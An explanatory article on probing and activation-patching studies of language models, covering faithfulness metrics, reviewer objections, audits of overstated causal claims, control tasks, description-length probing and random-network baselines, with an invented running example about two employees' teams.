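# Common objections to probing and patching studies of language models, and how studies answer them

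## What do probing and patching papers claim, and what are the claims based on?

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts how it continues. Its developers design the training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of them, and the finished model comes with no description of how it arrives at its answers. Interpretability researchers try to work out how it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

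A probing study trains a small classifier on activations, the numbers computed inside a model, to test whether they can be used to predict some property of the input, such as the grammatical role of a word. A patching study copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Probing came first and, by Barez and colleagues' account, flourished between 2016 and 2019, producing a long list of information present in activations. The search for "circuits", which relies on patching, began with image models and later spread to language models.

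*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the field by where the researcher starts. Some researchers take a network apart and ask what each part does. Others, including those who use probing, start from a human concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it. Both kinds of paper tend to make short claims such as "the model represents X" or "these heads perform Y". Such a claim can mean several things, some much stronger than others, and published reviews raise objections about the difference.

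### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a list of numbers called a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors in turn. The vector at a given layer and token position is an *activation*. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, components that move information from one token position to another. A 20-token sentence therefore produces 240 layer outputs of 768 numbers each, not counting the outputs of individual heads. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

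An activation's position in the text matters as much as its layer. Models like GPT-2 process text from left to right, so an activation can carry information only about its own token and the tokens before it. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has compared two people has to look at a position where the text has already described both.

### Probes

A *probe* is a classifier that predicts a property of the input from an activation. Most probes are linear. For an activation **a**, a linear probe computes

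p = σ(**w** · **a** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here **w** holds one weight for each number in **a**, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as the probability that the property holds. Training the probe is a search for a single direction in activation space along which positive and negative examples separate.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on causal claims in interpretability, gives a hypothetical example involving sentiment. The researcher runs the model on texts labeled positive or negative and saves the activation at layer 12 for each. The researcher then adjusts **w** and b, leaving the model's own weights unchanged, until p is high for the positive texts and low for the negative ones. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on held-out texts, which were not used in the fitting, and it predicts 92%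 of the labels correctly. This test is needed because a probe with several hundred weights can easily fit quirks found only in the training texts. If a probe beats guessing on held-out texts, the property is called *decodable* from the activation, whether or not the model uses the information.

Accuracy depends on a cut-off, usually p = 0.5. Many papers also report AUROC, or report it instead, because it doesn't need a cut-off. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two positive texts the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative texts 0.6 and 0.2. The positive text scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, although accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is only 50%. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 1 means every positive example scores higher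 than every negative one.

### Templates, fields and an invented study

Both techniques need many similar prompts with known answers, which researchers usually generate from *templates*, fixed sentence frames with slots called *fields*. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates with random names, places and items to study indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task has stayed popular partly because its prompts can be generated this way. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a preprint that also studies the task, lists the controlled variation of names, places, objects and syntax as one of the task's attractions.

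The following study is invented, and serves as a running example. Its template reads:

*NAME works in CITY on floor FLOOR for the TEAM team. NAME works in CITY on floor FLOOR for the TEAM team. Are they on the same team?*

Each person has four fields: name, city, floor and team. In one prompt, Ana works in Oslo on floor 3 for the design team, Ben works in Oslo on floor 5 for the design team, and the right answer is "Yes". The researchers run a model on a few thousand such prompts, save the activation at the last token in layer 8, and train a probe to predict whether the two teams match. The probe reaches 96% accuracy on held-out prompts. They then do some patching and conclude that the model represents "same team".

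Suppose the researchers filled the template from a plausible staff list in which every team has its own office, with design in Oslo and sales in Lima. Two people then share a team exactly when they share a city, so a probe that detected only whether the two city names match would score 100% on "same team". If instead 90% of the same-team pairs and only 10% of the other pairs shared a city, city alone would still give the right answer 90% of the time, given equal numbers of both kinds. Testing on held-out prompts would not reveal the problem, because they come from the same list. City is here a *shared field*, one whose value, or whose agreement between two items, is common to the compared examples and can therefore reveal the label. The researchers would see the same 96% whether the probe had found team or city.

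### Activation patching, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe *activation patching* as three runs of the model on two prompts. They use "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the same words with the Colosseum. With Ana and Ben the procedure goes like this:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt in which both people work for the design team, and the researcher saves its activations. The model favours "Yes".
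2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes the same prompt with one field changed, so that Ben works for the sales team. It favours "No".
3. **Patched run.** The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place, say layer 8 at the last token, the researcher overwrites the activation with the one from the clean run. Every later layer computes from the altered value.

The measure is usually the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Zhang and Nanda put it on a common scale by dividing the change that the patch brings about by the full distance between the clean and the corrupted run:

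(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

If the clean run gives +3, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run +1.5, the patch has restored 3.5 of the 5 units, for a score of 0.7. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it restored the whole clean preference. The researcher then repeats the patched run for other layers, positions or heads to map where a swap matters.

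Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to plain probability for exploratory work, because it is unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a component that only signals that a yes-or-no answer is due. They also distinguish two directions of patching, which can give different results for the same component. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows which activations suffice to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run shows which ones the behaviour needs.

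Patching measures only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping with a sentence about the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark, while swapping with an Italian version of the same sentence traces how it handles the language. In the Ana and Ben pair above, both people work in Oslo in both prompts, so a head that only compares their cities produces the same output in the clean and corrupted runs, and swapping it changes nothing. Patching can therefore miss a cause that depends on a field the prompts share, including a field that can reveal the label to a probe.

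### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers also use patching of single places to support a larger claim, that a subset of a model's components and connections, called a *circuit*, carries out a task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task. Counting each head only at the token positions where it acts, the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

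To test the circuit, they kept those heads running and knocked out all the others by replacing each one's output with its average over sentences from the same template that mention three unrelated names, rather than setting it to zero. The average keeps what such sentences have in common, for instance that a name should come next, but removes information about which name. Across 100,000 examples, the full model had a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, and the circuit on its own had about 3.10.

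*Faithfulness* is the circuit's behaviour divided by the full model's, here 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain how to read other values. Above 100%, the circuit's output favours the right answer more strongly than the full model's does, and below zero it favours the wrong one. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness of 0.20 for one type of garden-path sentence (a sentence whose opening invites a wrong reading) and 3.48 for another. A circuit at 3.48 is not a better copy of the model than one at 1, so higher faithfulness is better only up to 1.

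Papers also define faithfulness in other ways, so readers comparing results need to check which definition each paper uses. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) subtracts the score of a model with all heads knocked out from both the circuit's score and the full model's score before comparing them, so that a circuit gets no credit for performance that remains without any heads. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) treats faithfulness as a distance between circuit and model, where lower is better. Wang and colleagues also use a distance in their formal definition, so their distance of 0.46 and the figure of 87% describe the same result.

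### Five claims in one sentence

"The model represents 'same team'" could assert any of the following, in rising order of strength.

| Claim | In the invented study | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | A probe predicts from layer 8 whether the teams match | Scores on held-out prompts |
| The probe reads that property and not another | It responds to matching teams, whatever the cities do | Prompts in which team and city come apart |
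| The model uses the property | The answer "Yes" depends on that information | Changing the activation and measuring the answer |
| The finding holds for other wordings | It survives when the sentences say "belongs to" or put the team first | Several templates |
| The finding holds in other models | It appears in models with a different developer, architecture and training recipe | Several model families |

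The order is a little rough. Showing that a model uses information, and not only that the information can be decoded, supports a stronger claim about one set of prompts in one model. The two claims at the bottom instead extend a claim to more prompts or models, which a researcher can do without strengthening it first. For example, a researcher could show that "same team" is decodable under twenty wordings in six models and still not know whether any of those models use it.

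### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues propose matching such claims to experiments using the three-level causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Under their rule, evidence from one level does not establish a claim at the next.

At the level of observation, a study can show only whether two things go together. A probe stays at this level however accurate it is, because the researcher only records what the model does. For the sentiment probe, Joshi and colleagues accept the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but reject the claims that the model represents sentiment there and that layer 12 computes it. Better data can strengthen a claim that is still observational. Joshi and colleagues point out that if honesty and formality rise and fall together in the examples, a feature that fits one label fits the other equally well,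 and only examples that separate the two can show which label it fits better. The same problem arises when city and team vary together.

Intervention means changing something and observing what happens. Patching and ablation are interventions, and so is steering, which adds a chosen vector to an activation. In a worked example from Joshi and colleagues, the researcher patches a single GPT-2 head, number 6 in layer 9, on the Mary-and-John task, and the answer shifts. This supports the claim that intervening on the head changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. It does not show that the head is *the* mechanism, since other routes may exist, or that the effect holds for every similar prompt. For claims about other wordings and other models, Joshi and colleagues use the theory of transportability, which deals with when a causal effect found in one setting holds in another. More patching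 on the original prompts cannot settle those claims.

Counterfactual claims concern one particular case, such as whether a model that answered "Yes" to a prompt would have answered "No" if the activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues hold that such claims require a structural model that specifies what stays fixed, and that most counterfactual statements in the literature are really interventional results, worded too strongly. This requirement may be too strict for the narrowest version of the question. A trained network has fixed weights, so with random sampling switched off, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation replaced and see whether the answer changes. The rerun doesn't show whether the replaced vector stood for team, city or some mixture, and the sentence about "same team" depends on knowing that.

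Their preprint also includes a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, which measured how often claims are worded more strongly than their methods support. A codebook assigned a level to each method and to the verb in each claim, with "encodes", "represents" and "computes" at the top. Under these rules, the invented study's conclusion would be two levels above its evidence if it rested on the probe alone. Of the 185 claims that received a score, 53.5% were worded too strongly. Most of these were one level too high, typically patching results described in terms of mechanisms, and 23 were two levels too high. The rate was around 53% in both the abstracts and the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not seem to explain the overstatement.

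The figure deserves some caution, partly because language models did most of the annotation. People wrote the definitions and checked a portion, and seven models agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is full agreement). The codebook also counted "may encode" as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims that went beyond their evidence only because they used a conventional verb or the phrase "the circuit", the share fell to 47%. They say the result measures how a reader could interpret the wording and should not count as evidence against the findings.

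## What do published reviews and audits object to?

Machine-learning conferences choose papers by peer review. Several anonymous reviewers score a submission and list its weaknesses, the authors reply in a rebuttal, and the reviewers may then change their scores. ICLR, one of the largest of these conferences, publishes the whole exchange, even for papers it rejects.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often reviews of interpretability papers raise each objection. The closest study, *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025), covers machine learning in general. It used a language model to label the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers named in 4,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and 2025. Among complaints about experiments, the most common were weak baselines, too few datasets or a limited domain, missing ablation tests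 and poor reproducibility. The objection that a probing result rests on a single template is a version of the "too few datasets" complaint. However, the labels don't separate out interpretability papers, so the evidence on those comes from individual cases and a few audits.

### The Mary-and-John paper at ICLR 2023

One well-documented case is the paper by Wang and colleagues on indirect object identification, which ICLR accepted in 2023. A researcher who helped respond to the reviewers later described the reviews and thought the most critical reviewer was right on important points.

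One of those points concerned the definition of the task. The submission described it roughly as completing the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", but the experiments measured only whether the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". A model that gives "the" a probability of 30%, "Mary" 2% and "John" 1% would succeed in the experiments, although it would rarely complete the sentence with "Mary". The authors clarified the definition near the end of the review process.

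The reviewer also questioned the use of averages. The circuit's faithfulness of 87% is a ratio of two averages, so errors on individual prompts can cancel out. If the full model scores +1 on one prompt and +5 on another, and the circuit scores +5 and +1, both average +3 and faithfulness is 100%, yet the circuit is off by 4 on each prompt. The alternative is to average the absolute gap between circuit and model across prompts. By the researcher's account, the circuit does not score well on that measure.

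The researcher nevertheless defends the original metric, arguing that some of the variation between prompts may be noise, and that an explanation of why a model does well at a task doesn't need to account for it. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about average performance. As the researcher concedes, it works less well if the aim is to understand the model's failures, because those may be part of the variation that averaging removes.

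The program chairs, who run the reviewing process, asked the authors to discuss limitations more fully and critically, and to rewrite the paper so that it justified its claims or stopped overstating them. The authors could meet both requests without running new experiments.

Peer review missed some problems. The researchers had corrected a flawed ablation in an early version, and one of them later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should not matter. A lenient version of the test, which did not restrict the model's feed-forward layers, preserved about 50% of the original logit difference. A stricter version, which preserved only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads, kept 22%. Results varied widely between prompts in both versions, so the percentages are rough,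 but they are far below 87%. The paper's own results helped inspire causal scrubbing, so the ICLR reviewers could hardly have asked for this test.

### Presence and use at NeurIPS 2020

The objection that a model may not use the information that can be read from it is older than the Mary-and-John paper. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) developed a new method because, they argued, many existing methods could show that information exists inside a model but not that the model uses it. They instead intervened on neurons and attention heads and measured the effect on gender bias in the output, an approach that anticipated activation patching.

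In one of the paper's public NeurIPS reviews, the reviewer repeats the argument that most methods identify "what information is present but not whether a model uses it". After reading the authors' response, the reviewer updated the score, wrote that the response had addressed most concerns, and recommended a clear acceptance. The objection helped the authors because their experiments answered it.

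The NeurIPS meta-review, which summarises the case for a decision, calls the experiments thorough. It mentions that the paper focuses on GPT-2 but does not treat the narrow choice of models as a weakness. This is one decision from 2020, and reviewers today may be stricter.

### An audit of unstated assumptions

Joshi and colleagues measured whether papers word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. In the preprint *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked at whether papers state the conditions under which their causal claims would follow from the data. Economists call these conditions identification assumptions.

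Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching: the patched components account for all the causal pathways behind the behaviour, the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel pathway, and the metric captures the property that the claim is about. In the invented study of Ana and Ben, a patch might restore 70% of the preference for "Yes". The result could be the same if the foreign activation triggered some other route to that answer, so the researchers must assume it did not in order to conclude that the model normally compares teams through the patched activation.

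Lin and Liu mainly object that papers cite a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two. They call this "validation metric substitution". For their first audit, they picked ten papers to cover four kinds of interpretability method, and one coder examined them. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five substituted a metric for the assumptions and three did so partially. The two that did not were both about failures of interpretability methods. The coder counted Wang and colleagues' paper among the five that substituted a metric, but also among the six that partly discussed their assumptions.

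In the second audit, two coders independently labelled 30 papers, reading only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Again they recorded no dedicated section. They found metric substitution in 19 papers if disagreements were settled in the papers' favour and in 26 if they were settled against them. On the stricter count, substitution was comparatively rare in patching papers, at two out of seven. Lin and Liu think earlier work on the pitfalls of patching may have made its users more careful.

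The coders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement, was 0.43 for metric substitution and only 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Another coder labeled the 30 records, and agreement with the settled labels on disclosure was 0.08, barely better than chance. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, since clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. Unclear coding rules, or abstracts with too little information to judge, could equally explain it.

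Lin and Liu regard the absence of any dedicated section in 30 papers as their firmest result. This is weak evidence, because someone who reads only the abstract can't know whether the main text has such a section. The finding of zero out of ten is better supported, since that audit included searches of the main texts, but ten hand-picked papers can't establish how common the problem is. Lin and Liu also say their counts are not estimates for the whole field.

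They propose that conferences add a disclosure rule to their submission checklists. Authors would have to:

1. say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
2. name the strategy that supports any causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it;
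5. discuss what happens to the conclusions if key assumptions fail.

The rule is easy to follow because the fourth requirement accepts a written statement in place of a test. This also limits what the rule can achieve, since researchers could list "the patch does not activate parallel pathways" as an assumption, describe a result that would refute it, and never check for that result. Lin and Liu acknowledge the risk of boilerplate and want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. Even an untested list would give reviewers specific assumptions to challenge.

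### Guidelines for auditing a study

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a position paper in the proceedings of the computational linguistics conference ACL, goes further and suggests what an auditor should check. It opens with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks multiply group elements. It calls for researchers to keep reviewing work after publication, on a shared platform that would also collect replications, negative results and critiques. It gives the later test of the Mary-and-John circuit, which appeared as a comment on a forum post, as one example of useful work that is easily lost.

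They describe their guidelines as examples for the community to refine. Several match the objections to probing and patching closely.

| Pitfall | Suggested check |
|---|---|
| A probing study mistakes correlation for causation | Follow the probe with causal interventions |
| The choice of corrupted prompt changes a patching result | Use several prompt distributions and track how the results vary |
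| A circuit's behaviour changes with prompt format or dataset | Test several templates, datasets and random seeds |
| The method might give similar results on a meaningless baseline | Run it on random models or scrambled labels and confirm that the results get worse |
| The paper shows only favourable examples | Use random or complete sets of examples and report negative cases |

Their tables of pitfalls don't cover results from a single model. The entry on probing also omits the case where a probe detects city instead of team, a mistake that intervening on the activation may not reveal.

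Lan and colleagues also give ten steps for auditing activation patching studies, including checking the prompts for leaked answers, confirming that the corrupted prompts are realistic and change the model's behaviour, reproducing some of the results, and repeating the analysis with other metrics and prompts. They illustrate the steps with an imaginary medical study that claims to have found the components a model uses to flag possible heart attacks. The auditors find the prompts and baselines sound and reproduce the main effects, but the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the logits for "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have little effect or a negative one, and the main claim fails. The example shows how a study can pass most of the steps and still be wrong, but because it is invented, it doesn't show how often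 an audit would find such an error.

Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor". A study can pass every test on a list that lacks the one that matters. They want guidelines to set minimum requirements and to be only one part of an evaluation.

### Three kinds of answer

Authors can answer an objection by running a new experiment, narrowing their claim, or explaining why they will do neither. The right choice depends on what the paper claims.

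If the existing evidence doesn't support a strong claim, only a new experiment can save it. If a reviewer suspects that the probe in the invented study picks up city rather than team, the researchers can write prompts in which people on the same team work in different cities and people in the same city work on different teams. This answer is convincing partly because the result may go against them. The main constraint is time, because authors often have only a week or two to respond. That is enough to rerun a probe on new prompts but perhaps not to repeat a whole circuit analysis.

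Narrowing the claim takes less work. The researchers could replace "the model represents 'same team'" with "a linear probe predicts, on held-out prompts from this template, whether the teams match". Their 96% accuracy supports that sentence even if the probe uses only the city. But the narrower finding is less interesting, and a reviewer may reasonably ask whether it still merits a paper. Wang and colleagues responded similarly when they clarified that their task was to prefer "Mary" to "John", which left their measurements unchanged.

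A reasoned refusal explains why the objection does not apply. Researchers who make a claim about only one model can decline to test five others, as long as they keep the title and abstract equally narrow. The defence of the averaged metric is also a refusal, and it holds only for a claim about average performance. Authors sometimes need to refuse because reviewers make mistakes. Human annotators who checked a sample of AI conference reviews judged 15.2% of the stated weaknesses to be incorrect or based on false premises about the paper. They also found that the paper already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions.

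### Which responses go with higher scores

Kargaran and colleagues compared review scores before and after rebuttals at ICLR 2024 and 2025, using a collection of over 19,000 papers and 74,000 reviews. These data again cover machine learning in general. Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025. They raised 17% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, and lowered about 1% in each year.

To see which responses were associated with a raised score, Kargaran and colleagues had a language model label the authors' strategies in their sample of papers, then fitted a regression to predict the change in score. The initial score and the other reviewers' scores were the strongest predictors. Among the strategies, clarification backed by evidence was positively associated with the change (a coefficient of 0.23), and vague or generic defence was negatively associated with it (−0.29). Disagreeing with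 the reviewer had a coefficient of −0.15, but this varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.13) that it is weak evidence on whether refusals hurt. The study did not sort responses into experiments, narrower claims and refusals, and evidence-backed clarification could include any of the three.

These are correlations, and even agreement or disagreement with no supporting argument went with raised scores (0.19). Reviewers are unlikely to find such replies persuasive, so part of the pattern may arise because authors reply briefly to minor complaints that reviewers were ready to drop. The preprint *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement* (Louis, Vanleke and colleagues, 2026) points to the same difficulty, noting that a change in score depends on the content of the rebuttal but also on the initial score, how far the reviewers agree, their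 confidence and the course of the discussion. A raised score is therefore poor evidence that the authors have met an objection.

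## Does high probe accuracy show anything about the model?

A reviewer could accept that the probe in the invented study predicts "same team" on 96% of held-out prompts and still question whether that accuracy reflects anything the model learned. The probe may have learned the task itself, from activations that record little more than the words of the prompt. Or the words may make the answer so easy to predict that a probe could succeed with any network's activations, even those of an untrained one.

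The objection is serious because activations preserve so much of the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a representation keeps all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training examples can learn any task from it. The paper proposes a test using control tasks, which researchers still use and adapt.

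### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. The probes did part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. Hewitt and Liang also trained each probe on a *control task*, for which they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. If they tagged "cat" as an adverb, every "cat" in the corpus counted as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags from text, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

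*Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A probe with a hidden layer can fit more complicated rules than a linear probe. With 1,000 hidden units, it was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it also learned nearly all the random ones, so its small advantage may come from the probe's flexibility. Shrinking the hidden layer restored much of the selectivity while barely reducing accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe's flexibility at the time, but it did not help.

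The flexible probe also often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural ones. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it picked up separate hints of "name" and "plural" and combined them itself.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. The second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, even though its accuracy alone would suggest that it had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe can do well on the real task by recognising words. Hewitt and Liang attribute the second layer's higher selectivity to word identity being harder to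 read there, so a probe must rely on something else to reach the same accuracy.

In the Ana and Ben example, the researchers could train the probe on arbitrary labels for pairs of teams, such as always "Yes" for design and sales and always "No" for design and design. Five teams make only 25 ordered pairs, few enough for a flexible probe to memorise. If the probe learned these labels as well as the real ones, its 96% accuracy would show that both team names can be read from the activation, but not that the model had compared them.

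### How much effort the probe needs

Researchers can change the selectivity they measure by changing the size of the probe or the amount of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found negative selectivity on ELMo's bottom layer, which represents each word without its context. A large probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten probe settings they tried.

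They propose measuring the *description length* of the labels instead. Imagine that a sender has the activations and their labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. One version of the method works like this:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at full price. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
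2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.15 bits if p is 0.9 and 6.6 bits if p is 0.01.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until the receiver has all the labels.

If the activations have a clear structure with respect to the labels, the probe learns it from the early blocks, and the labels in later blocks take few bits to encode. A probe that has to memorise the labels needs many bits until late in the process, even if it ends up just as accurate. On the bottom layer, the real tags took 173 kilobits and the random tags took 302, although the probe was more accurate on the random tags. One layer up, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random tags took 515. The real tags had the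 shorter code in all ten settings.

A different version of the method also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's own weights, and removes units that don't reduce the total. The probe on ELMo's first layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. It kept 55 and 35 units when trained on the real tags, and 272 and 260 when trained on the random ones. The block-by-block version is easier to adopt because it uses an ordinary probe. It requires about ten extra training runs on growing shares of the data, which take very little compute for a linear probe.

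### The case for a stronger probe

Both methods treat a powerful probe as a problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about a property T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. No probe can have an average prediction loss below H(T | R). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives an estimate that is too low, if anything, and a better probe brings it closer to the truth. On this view a weak probe is simply a poor instrument, and Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task poses a false choice.

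Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their argument, total information is a poor way to find out what a model has learned. A model computes its activations from the sentence, and processing can't add information about a property that the sentence didn't already contain. It also loses none if every word in every context gets its own distinct vector, which is a mild assumption. The activations then hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text, and a perfect probe would confirm this for almost any model. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract, which is close to what description length measures.

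They also compared the activations with a reduced version that keeps only the identity of each word. For BERT, an early transformer, they estimated that the full activations contain more information about parts of speech than the reduced version in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, they estimated that the full activations contain more information in every language, but at most 12% more.

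Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the supposedly false dichotomy is valid in information-theoretic terms. They also showed that the control task and Pimentel and colleagues' control have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms. In experiments, the two methods led to very similar choices of probe.

The right probe depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that a layer contains no information about teams should try the strongest probe available, because a linear probe's failure proves little. Showing that the information is there in a simple, accessible form requires a simple probe and a control.

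Control tasks can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that high accuracy on random tags must be due entirely to the probe. The random tags depend on word identity, which activations encode, so a probe that retrieves it well will look unselective.

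### Shuffled labels

A simpler control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the examples. The preprint *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for networks trained on small formal tasks such as parity, which means deciding whether a count is odd or even. Across ten shuffles and three training runs of each model, average control accuracy on parity was between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the unshuffled labels scored at least 99.97%.

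Shuffling the labels is a narrower test than giving each word a fixed random tag. It leaves no pattern that carries over to held-out examples, so even a very flexible probe should score near chance. A score well above chance would indicate a fault in the procedure, such as choosing the best of many layers on the test data. The test doesn't measure how much the probe could have memorised if each word had always had the same label.

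Researchers can make the control stricter by shuffling labels only within groups. The preprint *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Shuffling the labels only among states at the same position lets the control probe use position too. The real probes still had a higher AUROC than the control probes in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. This is strong evidence that the real probes detect more than position, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

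### Untrained networks

None of these controls shows that training put the information there. To test this, researchers run the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Probes do surprisingly well on such networks. When Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and randomised everything above them, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. The difference was clearer in description length, which rose from 192 to 294 kilobits.

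*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025, preprint) also randomises the word vectors. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions using the standard analysis of the time. In their equivalent experiment, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a fully randomised BERT. Using the activations, a simple probe predicted better than chance whether a review was positive or negative.

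A probe can learn to detect sentiment even from a random network. Each word still has its own fixed vector, and averaging over a sentence preserves some trace of which words were in it. The probe can then learn to associate the trace of "terrible" with negative reviews.

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher randomises the network B times, trains a probe on each copy, and computes

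p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

The test compared a trained BERT with 20 random networks. On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test, and their advantage over the random networks was much smaller than their advantage over a simple baseline.

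BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A trained layer must therefore beat all 20 to pass at the usual 5% level, and one random network that scores well by chance can make it fail. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers. More random networks would allow a finer test with modest extra compute, since none of them needs training, although each needs its own activations and probe.

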